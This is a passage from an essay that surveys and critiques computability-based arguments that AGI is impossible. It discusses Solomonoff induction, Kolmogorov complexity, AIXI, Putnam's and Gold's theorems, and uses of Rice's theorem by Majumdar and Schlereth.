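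Children show that suitable assumptions exist. A child learns to behave like a person in about twenty years, from a limited sample of human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that thinking is computation, so on their view a child's brain is a computational system that learns human behaviour in a practical amount of time. They could reply that children are born with much of the solution, which engineers would also have to discover. This is a fair reply, but the question then becomes how hard it is to find those inborn assumptions. The Ingenia theorem does not apply to that question, because its proof covers only learners that must handle every distribution.

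*Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that carried the original paper, published a version of Guerzhoy's reply in 2026. Van Rooij and Guest, who co-wrote the original paper, have restated its conclusion, calling AI systems decoys and maintaining that these systems cannot scale. This does not repair the proof, which still lacks a reason to think that human behaviour is among the distributions that are hard to learn.

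Guerzhoy (2026) argues in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language, so if producing such creatures is an intractable problem, either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. He finds it easier to doubt that P ≠ NP than to believe in such an accident, and he suggests that critics who assume P ≠ NP may be begging the question.

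This argument has less force against the Ingenia theorem than it seems to, because evolution was not solving AI-by-Learning. It had no samples of human behaviour to match, and a quite different intelligent creature would have been an equal success. It also had billions of years and a whole planet, so its success does not show that engineers could do the same in a reasonable time. The argument is more of a problem for Landgrebe and Smith, who argue that engineering general intelligence requires a mathematical model of the brain, since natural selection produced brains without a model of anything. They could answer that evolution produced organisms and not machines, but they would then need to explain why trial and error could never produce an intelligent program.

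## The view that abstraction is a search for short programs

Roli and colleagues argue that a learning program can never reach a hypothesis it did not start with. Some computer scientists reply that a learner could start with every hypothesis a program can express. In Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory, the learner does this and gives the most weight to the hypotheses with the shortest programs. Finding an abstraction then means finding a short program that accounts for many observations. No computer can carry out the ideal version, but the theory's defenders regard it as a standard that computers can approach.

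### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) compares a string of a trillion zeros with a string of a trillion coin tosses. The zeros have very low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times, and the number "one trillion" takes only 40 bits to write. The coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than the string itself, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings.

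The binary digits of π look as irregular as coin tosses, yet a short program can compute any number of them. Kolmogorov complexity (K) therefore takes into account every pattern that a program could exploit, including patterns nobody has noticed.

The knockout tournament from Simon and Newell illustrates the link with abstraction. A table of the number of matches for every tournament of up to a million players has about a million entries. The program "subtract one from the number of players" replaces the whole table, and it is short because it ignores everything else about the tournaments.

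A string's Kolmogorov complexity, K, depends on the programming language, but only by a bounded amount. Any general-purpose language can run programs written in another with a translator. If the translator is 1,000 bits long, changing the language adds at most 1,000 bits to the complexity of any string, however long.

### Solomonoff's predictor

Intelligence tests often ask for the next number in a sequence such as 2, 4, 6, 8. Legg and Hutter point out that the formula 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48 fits these four numbers as well as 2k does, but gives 58 as the fifth. People answer 10 because they prefer the simpler rule.

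Solomonoff made the preference for short programs exact. His predictor gives each program a starting weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, where ℓ is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. It discards every program whose output disagrees with the data and predicts what comes next by taking a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) traces the two parts of this rule to Epicurus, who advised keeping every theory that fits the observations, and to William of Ockham, who advised preferring the simplest.

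In a simplified example, only two programs fit the data 010101. One is 5 bits long and repeats 01 forever, so it predicts 0. The other is 9 bits long and prints only ones after the third repetition, so it predicts 1. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/512, a ratio of 16 to 1, so the predictor gives 0 a probability of 16/17, or 94%. If the next bit is 1, the first program no longer fits the data, and the predictor uses only the second. In reality, infinitely many programs fit the data, but the procedure is the same.

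This predictor provably learns quickly. Suppose the data come from a program of N bits. That program never makes a mistake, so it keeps its weight of 2<sup>−N</sup>. The weights of all programs initially sum to at most 1, because no program's code is the beginning of another's. Each wrong vote eliminates programs with at least half the remaining weight. The total can halve at most N times without falling below the weight of the correct program, so the predictor makes at most N mistakes, however long the data continue.

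*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) explains that a similar guarantee covers sources with an element of chance. If μ is the source, the expected total of the predictor's squared errors over an endless sequence is at most K(μ) × ln 2. For a source whose complexity, K(μ), is 1,000 bits, that total is at most about 693.

Nobody has to list the possible sources for this predictor or tell it which categories matter. Its frame is the set of all programs, which contains every hypothesis that a computer can express, including ones about engine blocks and coconuts, so Roli and colleagues' argument from a missing hypothesis no longer applies. They could still object that this frame is fixed, but they would have to argue that the world contains useful patterns that no program could describe.

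### From prediction to action

Most problems require action as well as prediction. Legg and Hutter describe an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins the coins if the guess is right. The rewards define the goal, so the scheme can represent any task that somebody can score. Legg and Hutter then define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

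Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ).

The sum covers every computable environment μ whose rewards never total more than 1, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. Simpler environments get more weight, so one with a complexity of 10 bits has about a thousand times the weight of one with 20 bits.

Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, scores very low on this measure because it can only play chess. A simple program that records which action has brought the best reward after each observation scores higher, and one that also takes account of the previous round scores higher still. Legg and Hutter do not know how well people would score, since much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses.

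AIXI, an agent Hutter defined in 2000, gets the highest possible score. It gives each environment its Solomonoff weight, drops the environments its experience has ruled out, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward across the rest. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter calls AIXI a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem but adds that it is more a definition than an algorithm.

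### Why no program can reach the ideal

Suppose that some program of 10,000 bits could calculate K(x) for every string x. A slightly longer program could use it to go through all strings in order, calculate the complexity of each, and print the first one whose complexity is over a million bits. Such a string must exist, because only finitely many programs have a million bits or fewer. The new program needs the original 10,000 bits, a few hundred more for the loop, and about 20 to write the number one million. A program of less than 11,000 bits would therefore print a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print. This is a contradiction, so no program can calculate K.

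A computer can still approach K(x) from above. The first upper limit is the length of a program that contains x and prints it. The computer then runs all shorter programs in rotation, a few steps at a time. Whenever one of them prints x and halts, the computer lowers the limit to that program's length. The limit eventually reaches K(x), but nobody can tell when, because a shorter program that is still running might yet print x and halt. Ruling this out would in general require solving the halting problem.

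Solomonoff's weights also have computable approximations. Grau-Moya and colleagues define a version that includes only programs up to a maximum length, stops each one after a fixed number of steps, and limits the output's length. The weight it gives any string rises towards the ideal value as the three limits increase.

The proof shows that perfect abstraction is not computable, but this does not establish the third premise, because people do not achieve perfect abstraction either. For example, most people would mistake a page of π's binary digits for a record of coin tosses, even though a short program can generate them.

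### Searching for programs

In 1973, Leonid Levin described a general method of searching for programs in phases. In phase i, the computer runs every program of at most i bits, giving each program of ℓ bits 2<sup>i − ℓ</sup> steps, and checks whether the output solves the problem. Shorter programs get more time, but every program eventually gets as much as it needs. Not counting the time spent on checking, the method finds a solution of ℓ bits that runs for t steps within about 4 × 2<sup>ℓ</sup> × t steps.

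For a 20-bit solution that runs for 1,000 steps, this limit is about four billion steps, or four seconds on a computer that does a billion steps a second. For a 100-bit solution with the same running time, the limit is about 160 quadrillion years on the same computer. A hundred bits is only about a dozen characters of text. Levin's search is completely general, but practical only when the solution is extremely short.

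One way to shorten solutions is to improve the language. DreamCoder, a system that Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, starts with some basic operations and a collection of tasks, such as sorting lists or drawing figures. It repeats three steps:

1. It searches for programs that solve the tasks, with a neural network suggesting which operations to try.
2. It looks for parts that recur in its solutions and adds them to a library as new operations.
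3. It trains the network on tasks it has solved and on tasks it makes up by running random programs from the library.

In the list tasks, DreamCoder built a routine for finding the largest number, used it in a routine for finding the nth largest, and used that to sort a list. A library like this can make a search much easier. Ten basic operations can form 10<sup>30</sup> sequences of thirty steps. If the library grows to fifty operations and the solution then takes only four steps, there are about six million sequences to try.

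Nobody gave DreamCoder these routines, and each one serves many tasks, so the system finds abstractions in the sense that matters to the second premise. It does only recombine the operations it started with, as Roli and colleagues would point out. But the basic operations of any general-purpose language can be combined into every possible program, so recombination in such a language limits how fast a system finds abstractions, not which ones it can find. A stronger criticism is that Ellis and colleagues chose the tasks, and a library is useful only if later problems resemble earlier ones.

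### Networks trained on random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to teach Solomonoff's predictor to neural networks. If coin tosses determine each bit of a program, any particular program of ℓ bits has probability 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, which is its Solomonoff weight. A network that learned to predict the output of these random programs perfectly would therefore have learned Solomonoff's predictor.

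Grau-Moya and colleagues generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps and kept up to 256 symbols of output. They trained five types of network in three sizes to predict the output, and the larger networks generally did better. As a benchmark, they calculated how well each output could be predicted from a shortened version of its program. All the networks beat this benchmark without seeing the programs, though the researchers call the benchmark rather loose.

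They also trained networks on simpler random sources, for which mathematicians know the best possible predictor. The largest of the Transformers, the type of network used in most language models, matched that predictor. But on sequences four times as long as those in training, the Transformers failed, while an older type of network called an LSTM did much better. A program that captured the rule behind the data would work at any length, so the Transformers had apparently learned something narrower.

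The evidence that the networks learned general skills is modest. Transformers trained only on random programs showed a small gain in accuracy on 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge they cannot guarantee that their networks have anything like Solomonoff's generality. They also note that random programs rarely produce the patterns people care about.

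Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculate how much extra prediction error can result when a network imitates the ideal predictor imperfectly. Suppose the network's average training loss is only η bits above the ideal predictor's. If environments appear in the same proportions as in training, the extra prediction error is also of order η. In a single environment μ, however, it can be of order η × 2<sup>K(μ)</sup>, which grows exponentially with the environment's complexity, K(μ).

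Their proof uses a predictor that fails on a rare kind of sequence. For example, one training sequence in a million might begin in a certain way, after which the predictor guesses the next 1,000 bits at random. This adds at most 0.001 bits to its average loss, so training would hardly correct it. But in an environment where every sequence begins that way, the predictor guesses those 1,000 bits at random every time.

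This result supports part of Landgrebe and Smith's argument about situations that the training data did not cover. A system can do extremely well on average and still fail badly on a rare type of problem. But Li and Teng also prove that the harm is limited when the frequencies of environments change only moderately. If no environment becomes more than C times as common as it was in training, the error is at most of order log C + Cη. Engineers can also protect a system against a rare type of problem by adding examples of it to the training data, but only if they know it exists.

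### What good compression proves

A program that predicts a text well can compress it, because it needs few bits to record symbols it gave a high probability. This is why Hutter set up a prize for compressing a gigabyte of Wikipedia. According to *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026), neural networks now lead that competition. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that large language models' ability to learn new tasks from a few examples might be a sign that they roughly approximate Solomonoff's predictor.

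*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects this inference. A system can compress data by exploiting statistical regularities, such as the frequency of certain letters, without weighting programs by anything like 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>. For example, ordinary compression software would barely compress the binary digits of π, although a short program can generate them. The objection is sound, but it applies only to the inference from compression. The paper accepts that a network trained to predict may also learn to carry out algorithms, and researchers would have to test for that separately.

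### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argues that performance alone is a poor measure of intelligence, because engineers can reach almost any level of skill at a given task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how hard it was to generalize. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and end up playing a game equally well, but one learned from ten matches and the other from ten million. By this definition, the first is more intelligent.

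Chollet uses Kolmogorov complexity to measure how hard it is to generalize. He starts with the shortest program that does well on the training examples and measures how much information it needs to do well on the test. If the program already works on the test, it needs almost no information, and the task requires no further abstraction.

Legg and Hutter count all computable environments, whereas Chollet wants to compare machines with people on tasks that matter to people, using only basic knowledge that people have from early childhood, such as the idea of an object. In ARC, his puzzle collection, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to find the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) treats these puzzles as compression problems and uses a neural network to approximate the best compressor.

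### Models built on demand

A person would have no hope of finding a complete model of the world by searching through programs. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* starts from the observation that people instead make small mental models for particular tasks with little effort. It argues that a general agent with suitable abstractions could act optimally in a huge range of settings. The harder problem is how an agent could come up with the right model for a situation it has never encountered.

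Lionel Wong, Katherine Collins and colleagues propose an answer in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025). Given a description of a situation, their system uses a language model to pick out relevant background knowledge and write a small program that represents the situation. The program contains probabilities, such as how likely a tired athlete is to lose. A standard inference procedure then runs the program to answer questions.

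The system was tested on stories about sports contests. The stories described new arrangements of causes and included details that a ready-made model of the sport would have left out. For example, a story of this kind might mention that a rower has swapped oars with a rival. The system's answers were closer to people's judgements than the language model's alone, whether it answered immediately or reasoned step by step first.

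This bears on Jaeger and colleagues' claim that no algorithm can pick out what is relevant before someone has defined the problem. Wong and colleagues' system is an algorithm, and it selects relevant facts and defines a problem from an ordinary description. But the description already puts the situation into words, and the language model learned what tends to be relevant from text that people wrote. The experiment also covers only one kind of subject. It shows that a computer can reproduce some human judgements of relevance, but a critic could still say that people made the original judgements.

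### Simplicity depends on the language

The choice of programming language has only a limited effect on Solomonoff's predictor. If a program that translates between two languages is 1,000 bits long, switching languages can add about 1,000 to the limit on the predictor's mistakes, which is negligible over a billion predictions. But people often have to act after seeing only a few examples, when a difference of 1,000 bits is enough to make almost any hypothesis look simplest.

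The effect on AIXI can be much worse. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) choose an arbitrary policy, such as doing nothing, and design a language that gives a very high weight to one particular world. This world behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but permanently stops giving reward once the agent deviates. AIXI will therefore follow the policy unless it expects almost no reward from it. It never discovers its mistake, because this world and the real one look the same to an agent that follows the policy. In a task where the agent has to predict bits, AIXI could get stuck with a policy that does worse than random guessing and is right only a third of the time.

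Legg and Hutter's measure has the same weakness. For every computable agent, including one that does nothing, there is a language in which it scores close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is only a relative theory of intelligence. They consider their examples unnatural, but nobody has satisfactorily defined which languages are natural for this purpose.

An agent can partly overcome a bad starting point by exploring more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, with hypotheses weighted by their current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike and Hutter discuss another exploring agent whose performance eventually approaches the optimum on average in every computable environment, but this agent has to take actions that it knows are probably very harmful or dangerous.

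These results undermine the claim that AIXI is an objective ideal. They show that a learner needs a language suited to its world, not that computers cannot find abstractions. Such a language can be learned, as DreamCoder's growing library shows. Grau-Moya and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, programmers can make some random programs more likely than others without losing universality. The conditions include giving every program some chance. When they did this, they obtained 137 times as many interesting programs.

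### Preferring the least restrictive hypothesis

Bennett (2023) argues in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* that the dependence on language is a sign of a deeper mistake. Software does nothing until hardware interprets it, so he thinks it makes no sense to call a program intelligent by itself. He compares doing so to Descartes's separation of mind from body. In his own theory, agents are part of their environment, and a learner should choose the weakest correct hypothesis instead of the shortest. The weakest hypothesis is the one that rules out the fewest possibilities.

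Suppose someone has seen several hot cups, all metal, and the right action was always to hold the cup by its handle. The hypotheses "hold it by the handle" and "it is metal, and hold it by the handle" agree about every cup so far. If cups can be metal or china and come in five colours, the first hypothesis allows ten kinds of cup and the second only five. Bennett's rule selects the first, which also works for china cups. The first is also shorter here, but a language with a single word for "metal and held by the handle" could make the second shorter without changing how many kinds of cup each hypothesis allows.

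Bennett argues that no rule for choosing hypotheses generalizes better than choosing the weakest one if all tasks are equally likely. In *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (2023), he found that the weakest hypotheses generalized 1.1 to 5 times as often as the shortest on binary arithmetic.

Bennett's argument assumes that all tasks are equally likely, which is as questionable here as in the no-free-lunch theorem. If simple patterns are more common in the world, as Goldblum and colleagues' results suggest, preferring short programs may work better than the argument implies. Arithmetic is also a narrow test.

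Bennett's measure avoids the choice of a programming language but still requires a vocabulary, the set of basic facts that a system can distinguish. If the vocabulary did not include what cups are made of, the two hypotheses about cups would be the same. Bennett calls the vocabulary a bottleneck on intelligence and identifies it with the system's physical make-up, which in living things is a product of evolution. Roli and colleagues would agree that the body matters, but Bennett treats both body and environment as computational, so his theory does not support their claim that organisms do something no computer could.

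## What is proved about the limits of computable learners

Solomonoff's ideal predictor learns every computable pattern, but no computer can run it. In 1963, a year before Solomonoff published his theory, the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that every predictor that a computer can run will miss some pattern that another program can generate. Several later theorems extend this result, and a few recent authors claim that theorems of this kind prove AGI is impossible.

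### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam was criticizing the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's search for formal rules to determine how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) reduces the criticism to two conditions that no method can meet together. The rules should eventually detect every computable pattern, and a computer should be able to follow them.

To see why, suppose that a program P takes any finite string of 0s and 1s and always returns a guess about the next symbol. Construct a sequence whose first symbol is the opposite of P's guess before it has seen anything, and whose every later symbol is the opposite of P's guess after seeing all the earlier ones. P is wrong about every symbol in this sequence, yet the sequence is computable, because a program can generate it by running P and reversing each guess.

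Suppose a predictor guesses whichever symbol has been more common so far, or 0 if there is a tie, and each symbol in the sequence is the opposite of its guess. The counts start tied, so it guesses 0 and the first symbol is 1. Now 1 is more common, so it guesses 1 and the next symbol is 0. That restores the tie, and the cycle repeats. The predictor gets every symbol of the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, ... wrong, even though the pattern is easy to spot.

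A programmer could add a rule for this case. If the last four symbols alternate, the improved predictor guesses that they will go on alternating. Otherwise it uses the old rule. It predicts 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on correctly from the fifth symbol. Its own opposite sequence begins with the same four symbols and then continues differently:

| Symbols so far | Rule that applies | Guess | Next symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
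| 1010 | Alternation | 1 | 0 |
| 10100 | 0 is more common | 0 | 1 |
| 101001 | Tie | 0 | 1 |
| 1010011 | 1 is more common | 1 | 0 |
| 10100110 | Tie | 0 | 1 |
| 101001101 | 1 is more common | 1 | 0 |
| 1010011010 | Alternation | 1 | 0 |

The last row again has a tie, and the last four symbols are again 1010, so the block 011010 repeats forever. A person would soon notice this pattern too. The programmer could add a rule for repeating blocks of any length, but the new predictor would have its own opposite sequence. Automating the additions would not help, because a program that kept inventing rules for the patterns it had missed would still be a single program, and reversing its guesses would produce a sequence on which every guess is wrong.

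If a predictor gives probabilities instead of definite guesses, the opposite sequence always continues with a symbol to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half, so the predictor never learns to predict it.

Putnam's argument shows that every computable predictor fails to predict some computable sequence. No computable sequence defeats every predictor, though, because a program that generates a sequence can also predict it perfectly.

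### Gold's theorem and the trouble with trying everything

In 1967 the computer scientist E. Mark Gold studied a learner that has to find the rule behind its data as well as predict what comes next. The learner sees the values of a function one at a time and, after each one, guesses a program that computes the function. It identifies the function "in the limit" if it eventually guesses a correct program and never changes that guess, even if it cannot determine that it has succeeded. For example, a learner that sees the squares 0, 1, 4, 9 might guess "always 0" after the first value, "the input itself" after the second and "the input squared" from the third onwards.

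Gold proved that no computable learner can identify every computable function in this way. Suppose one could, and it has named a program after seeing some values. Continuing the data with zeros forever gives a different function from continuing it with ones forever, so the learner must eventually name different programs for the two. At least one continuation would therefore make it drop its current program. A computer can search for such a continuation, add it to the data and repeat. The result is a computable function for which the learner changes its program infinitely many times.

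A learner can try programs in turn to learn any collection of functions if a fixed rule can list programs that compute them and always give an answer. The learner keeps the first program on the list that fits the data and moves on when that program fails. All formulas built from whole numbers by adding and multiplying, for instance, form such a collection.

But no algorithm can list programs for all the computable functions that have a value for every input without also listing programs that sometimes run forever. Sterkenburg gives the standard proof, a diagonal argument like Cantor's. If f<sub>1</sub>, f<sub>2</sub>, f<sub>3</sub> and so on were a list of all these functions and no others, the function g(n) = f<sub>n</sub>(n) + 1 would be computable and always have a value, but it would differ from every function on the list. A learner that tried all programs could get stuck waiting for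 one that never finishes. If it set a time limit, it might reject a slow but correct program.

### Predictors that are almost computable

Solomonoff and Levin tried to avoid the diagonal argument by relaxing the demand for computability. They required only that a computer can approach the weights from below, and the class of all weightings with this property contains a universal member. But the difficulty returns in prediction, because the probability of the next symbol is one weight divided by another. As the estimates of both weights rise, their ratio may go up or down, and nobody can tell how close the current ratio is to the true one.

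Anyone who uses the predictor therefore has to stop at some estimate. Sterkenburg points out that if a program decides when to stop, the predictor and that program together form an ordinary computable predictor, which fails on some computable sequence. If no program can make the decision, a computer cannot implement the predictor.

A more powerful machine would have the same problem. If every program could consult an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any ordinary program halts, a predictor could learn every ordinary computable sequence. But programs with the oracle could also generate new sequences, including one that reverses each of the predictor's guesses, which the predictor would always get wrong. The same thing happens with stronger oracles. Putnam's argument therefore applies beyond computers, to any class of methods that includes the reversal of each of its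 predictors. No predictor in such a class can learn every pattern that the class can generate.

Defenders of Solomonoff's theory say that computers can at least approximate the ideal. Sterkenburg finds this claim nearly trivial, because for any computable method we can choose a programming language and limits on running time that make the method count as an approximation. A computable approximation also lacks the ideal predictor's one distinctive virtue, the ability to learn every computable pattern. Sterkenburg recommends asking which inductive bias a learner has and which data that bias suits.

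Putnam also wanted a language rich enough to express the hypotheses of science, which requires arithmetic. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows how much harder this makes the task. It begins with a system from 1982 in which every truth of arithmetic has a probability of 1. Alfred Tarski had proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true statements of arithmetic. If arithmetic could define the system's probabilities, "has a probability of 1" would be such a formula. Arithmetic therefore cannot define the probabilities, so no program can compute them.

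Mercier and colleagues then base the probabilities on what can be proved instead of what is true. This makes the probabilities arithmetically definable, but still not computable. These limits apply to an ideal reasoner. No person is certain of every arithmetical truth, and it is reasonable to be unsure about a long calculation before finishing it.

### Predictors for patterns of limited complexity

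We could keep the learner computable and require it to learn only some computable patterns. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considers predictors that learn every sequence up to a given Kolmogorov complexity, meaning every sequence that some program of at most n bits can generate. He counts a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stops making mistakes on it.

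Such predictors exist for every n. Of the programs of up to n bits, some number h print symbols forever, and the rest stop or get stuck. A predictor with h built in can run all the programs side by side until h of them have printed enough symbols, and then follow one that agrees with the data. Once the data are long enough, only the h programs that print forever reach that many symbols, and the wrong ones among them have already disagreed with the data. Writing h takes about n bits, so the predictor is only slightly longer than n bits.

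A predictor that learns every sequence generated by a program of at most n bits cannot be much shorter than n bits itself. Every predictor has an opposite sequence, in which each symbol is the reverse of what it predicts. The program for that sequence is only slightly longer than the predictor, since it consists of the predictor and an instruction to reverse its answers. If the predictor were much shorter than n bits, the opposite sequence would be one of those it has to learn, but it gets every symbol wrong.

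A length of n bits is manageable, since a gigabyte holds eight billion bits, but finding h is difficult. If a short program could calculate h for every n, combining it with the search would give a short predictor for highly complex sequences, and Legg has shown that no such predictor exists. So no general method can produce a suitable predictor for every n, even though one exists for each.

Legg also proved that no one can identify these predictors mathematically beyond a certain n, which he estimates at about 1,000. Suppose that, for some large n, a proof existed that a particular program learns every sequence of complexity up to n. A short program could search through all proofs until it found this one, then run the predictor it described. That short program would then predict all those sequences, which is impossible. Legg concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point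 become mainly experimental. The theorem applies only to guarantees that cover every sequence up to the given complexity, so it does not rule out proofs about narrower ranges.

Another of his results matters more for the argument against AGI. One short predictor learns every sequence that some program can generate fast enough, printing the first n symbols in fewer than 2<sup>n</sup> steps for all n beyond some point. After seeing n symbols, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2<sup>n+1</sup> steps. It then predicts the next symbol using the first program, in a fixed order, that has printed those n symbols and one more. The only sequences it can miss are extremely slow to generate, with every program for them taking at least 2<sup>n</sup> steps for infinitely many n.

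The predictor is just as impractical. On a computer doing a billion steps a second, it could take over an hour to make a prediction after 20 symbols and about 150 million years after 40. So for any pattern that a person or machine could generate in a reasonable time, the problem with universal learning is that it takes too long, not that it is uncomputable.

### Generality relative to a range of tasks

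No program can solve every problem, but a learner can still be general over some range of tasks. Angshul Majumdar's *The Relativity of AGI* therefore defines an agent as generally intelligent only relative to a family of tasks, the probability of meeting each one, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of resources such as time, memory and data.

Suppose an agent scores 0.9 on each of 99 tasks and 0.1 on one more. Its average is 0.892 if all hundred tasks are equally likely, but 0.1 if it meets only the last one. An agent has a high average for every possible mix of tasks only if it does well on every task.

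Majumdar infers that nobody can meaningfully call a system AGI without specifying the mix. The same is true of people, since a good surgeon would look incompetent in a test made up entirely of navigating by echoes. Defenders of AGI can respond by specifying the mix, perhaps as the paid work people do in a given year. Majumdar objects that people differ too much in their abilities and upbringing to provide a clear standard. This makes the standard vague, but it can still have clear cases, just as someone seven feet tall is tall even though no exact height separates tall people from the rest.

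Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can destroy an agent's generality. The proof replaces a fraction of the tasks with one the agent fails, but it works only if that fraction exceeds the failure rate the definition tolerates. If the definition tolerates failure on 5% of tasks and the agent currently succeeds on every task, replacing 4% of them leaves it within the limit. A tiny change could push an agent near the limit over it, but the same is true of any test with a pass mark.

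### Rice's theorem and certificates of generality

Majumdar's other main claim is that no program can reliably certify which agents are generally intelligent. It relies on Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953 and which concerns properties of what a program does rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property.

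The proof uses the halting problem. Suppose a program C could always determine whether a program passes some test of general intelligence. A program that never responds fails the test, and we assume that some program A passes. To find out whether another program B ever stops, we write a new program that first runs B and, if B stops, behaves exactly like A. The new program passes if B stops and fails if it doesn't. C could therefore be used to determine whether any program B stops, which no program can do in every case.

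Rice's theorem allows proofs about particular programs. No program can determine, for every program, whether it adds whole numbers correctly, but engineers can prove that a particular program does. The theorem also does not show whether a property is rare. Because of the assumption about A, Majumdar's result applies only if some agents qualify as AGI, so it cannot help show that AGI is impossible.

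The result also has a gap, because Majumdar's agents must work within a budget, whereas Rice's theorem covers programs that may run for any length of time. The new program in the proof might run B for centuries before behaving like A, which would exceed any reasonable time limit. If every task has a time limit, an examiner can run an agent on a random sample of tasks. With 10,000 tasks, the success rate in the sample will usually be within about one percentage point of the true rate. This doesn't give absolute certainty, but people don't usually demand that before accepting that somebody is competent.

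Majumdar concludes that AI systems cannot safely rely on certifying their own generality as they improve themselves. This warning about certification is reasonable, but it does not rule out improvement by trial and testing. Majumdar accepts that an agent may improve its performance on the tasks it observes.

### The Infinite Choice Barrier

In *The Infinite Choice Barrier*, Max Schlereth uses Rice's theorem to argue for a much stronger conclusion, that no program can come within a given margin of the best answer to every problem. He measures programs against perfect answers instead of human ones. He argues that coming this close on every problem is a non-trivial property of a program's behaviour. By Rice's theorem, no program can determine which programs have this property, and from this he infers that no program has it.

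This inference is invalid, because correct addition is also a non-trivial property of behaviour and many programs have it. The proof's conclusion also contradicts its premise that the property is non-trivial, which means that at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. If no program could come close enough to the best answers, the property would be trivial and Rice's theorem would not apply.

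Schlereth also makes three more specific claims. "Semantic Closure" is the claim that a program with a finite set of symbols cannot form a concept that needs a symbol outside that set. On this view, a program that knew only Newton's physics could not arrive at Einstein's idea that time is relative. The claim assumes that every new concept requires a new basic symbol. But Einstein explained special relativity in ordinary German and the mathematical notation of his day, and 0 and 1 are enough to write any text or program.

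Schlereth also claims that no program can construct a new frame, meaning a set of symbols and rules that goes beyond the program's own. But Turing's universal machine can follow any table of rules written on its tape, and a program can write such tables. A program that generated every possible text in turn would eventually write down every computable set of rules. Recognizing a useful set is the hard part, and Schlereth's argument does not show that doing so is uncomputable.

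Schlereth's remaining claim is that statistical learning must fail when extreme results are so common that the average is infinite. He associates such distributions with business and social life. Suppose that the chance of a project earning more than x million pounds is 1/x, for any x of at least 1. The average is infinite, so the average of past results never settles. But half of all projects earn more than two million pounds, and a program can easily estimate this median from past results. An infinite average therefore makes some methods of prediction fail, but it does not rule out learning in general.

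Schlereth denies treating people as exceptional. In his view, people decide problems that no program can compute, though they may still get them wrong. This concession defeats his argument, because a program can also stop after a minute and give its best guess. If a wrong answer counts as a decision, programs can decide such problems too. If only correct answers count, he has to show that people reliably find them. In an online discussion of the work, a reader objected that people cannot generalize to everything either. Someone defending it replied that people resemble algorithmic systems in some ways but that there is obviously more to them, which is the claim the proof needed to establish.

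In *AGI Is Mathematically Impossible (3)*, a follow-up posted in 2025 under the name ICBTheory, Schlereth uses Kolmogorov complexity. He argues that most real-world problems are incompressible, meaning that no description of the problem is shorter than the problem itself, and that nobody can generalize from what cannot be compressed.

Most long strings are incompressible, but real problems are not random strings, and Goldblum and colleagues found that real data sets compress well. It would also be hard to prove that any particular large problem is incompressible, for much the same reason that no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity. More importantly, a simple method can solve an incompressible problem. Two random million-digit numbers have no short description, but the method of addition taught in school gives their sum.

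### Capabilities already in the program

In *On the Computability of Artificial General Intelligence*, Mappouras and Rossides (2025) look for the upper limits of any algorithm, present or future. They conclude that AI models can demonstrate functional capabilities that already exist, along with combinations and permutations of them. This rules out AGI only if general intelligence requires some other kind of capability, and whether it does depends on what counts as already existing.

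In a narrow sense, a program has a capability only if it can already perform the task, so learning programs acquire new capabilities all the time. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and, by playing against itself, learned to beat one of the strongest chess programs of the time.

On a broad reading, a program already has every capability that running it would eventually produce, including AlphaZero's skill at chess. Like Roli and colleagues' reply about chess programs, this reading makes the conclusion true by definition, so the conclusion no longer restricts what a program can achieve.

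"Combinations" is just as broad a term, since combinations of a few basic operations include every possible program. Human inventions also combine existing things, as a printed book combines letters, ink and paper. Mappouras and Rossides discuss what their result means for the origins of human intelligence, but the result has no special consequences for people unless human creativity involves something other than combination.

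### From universal learners to human ones

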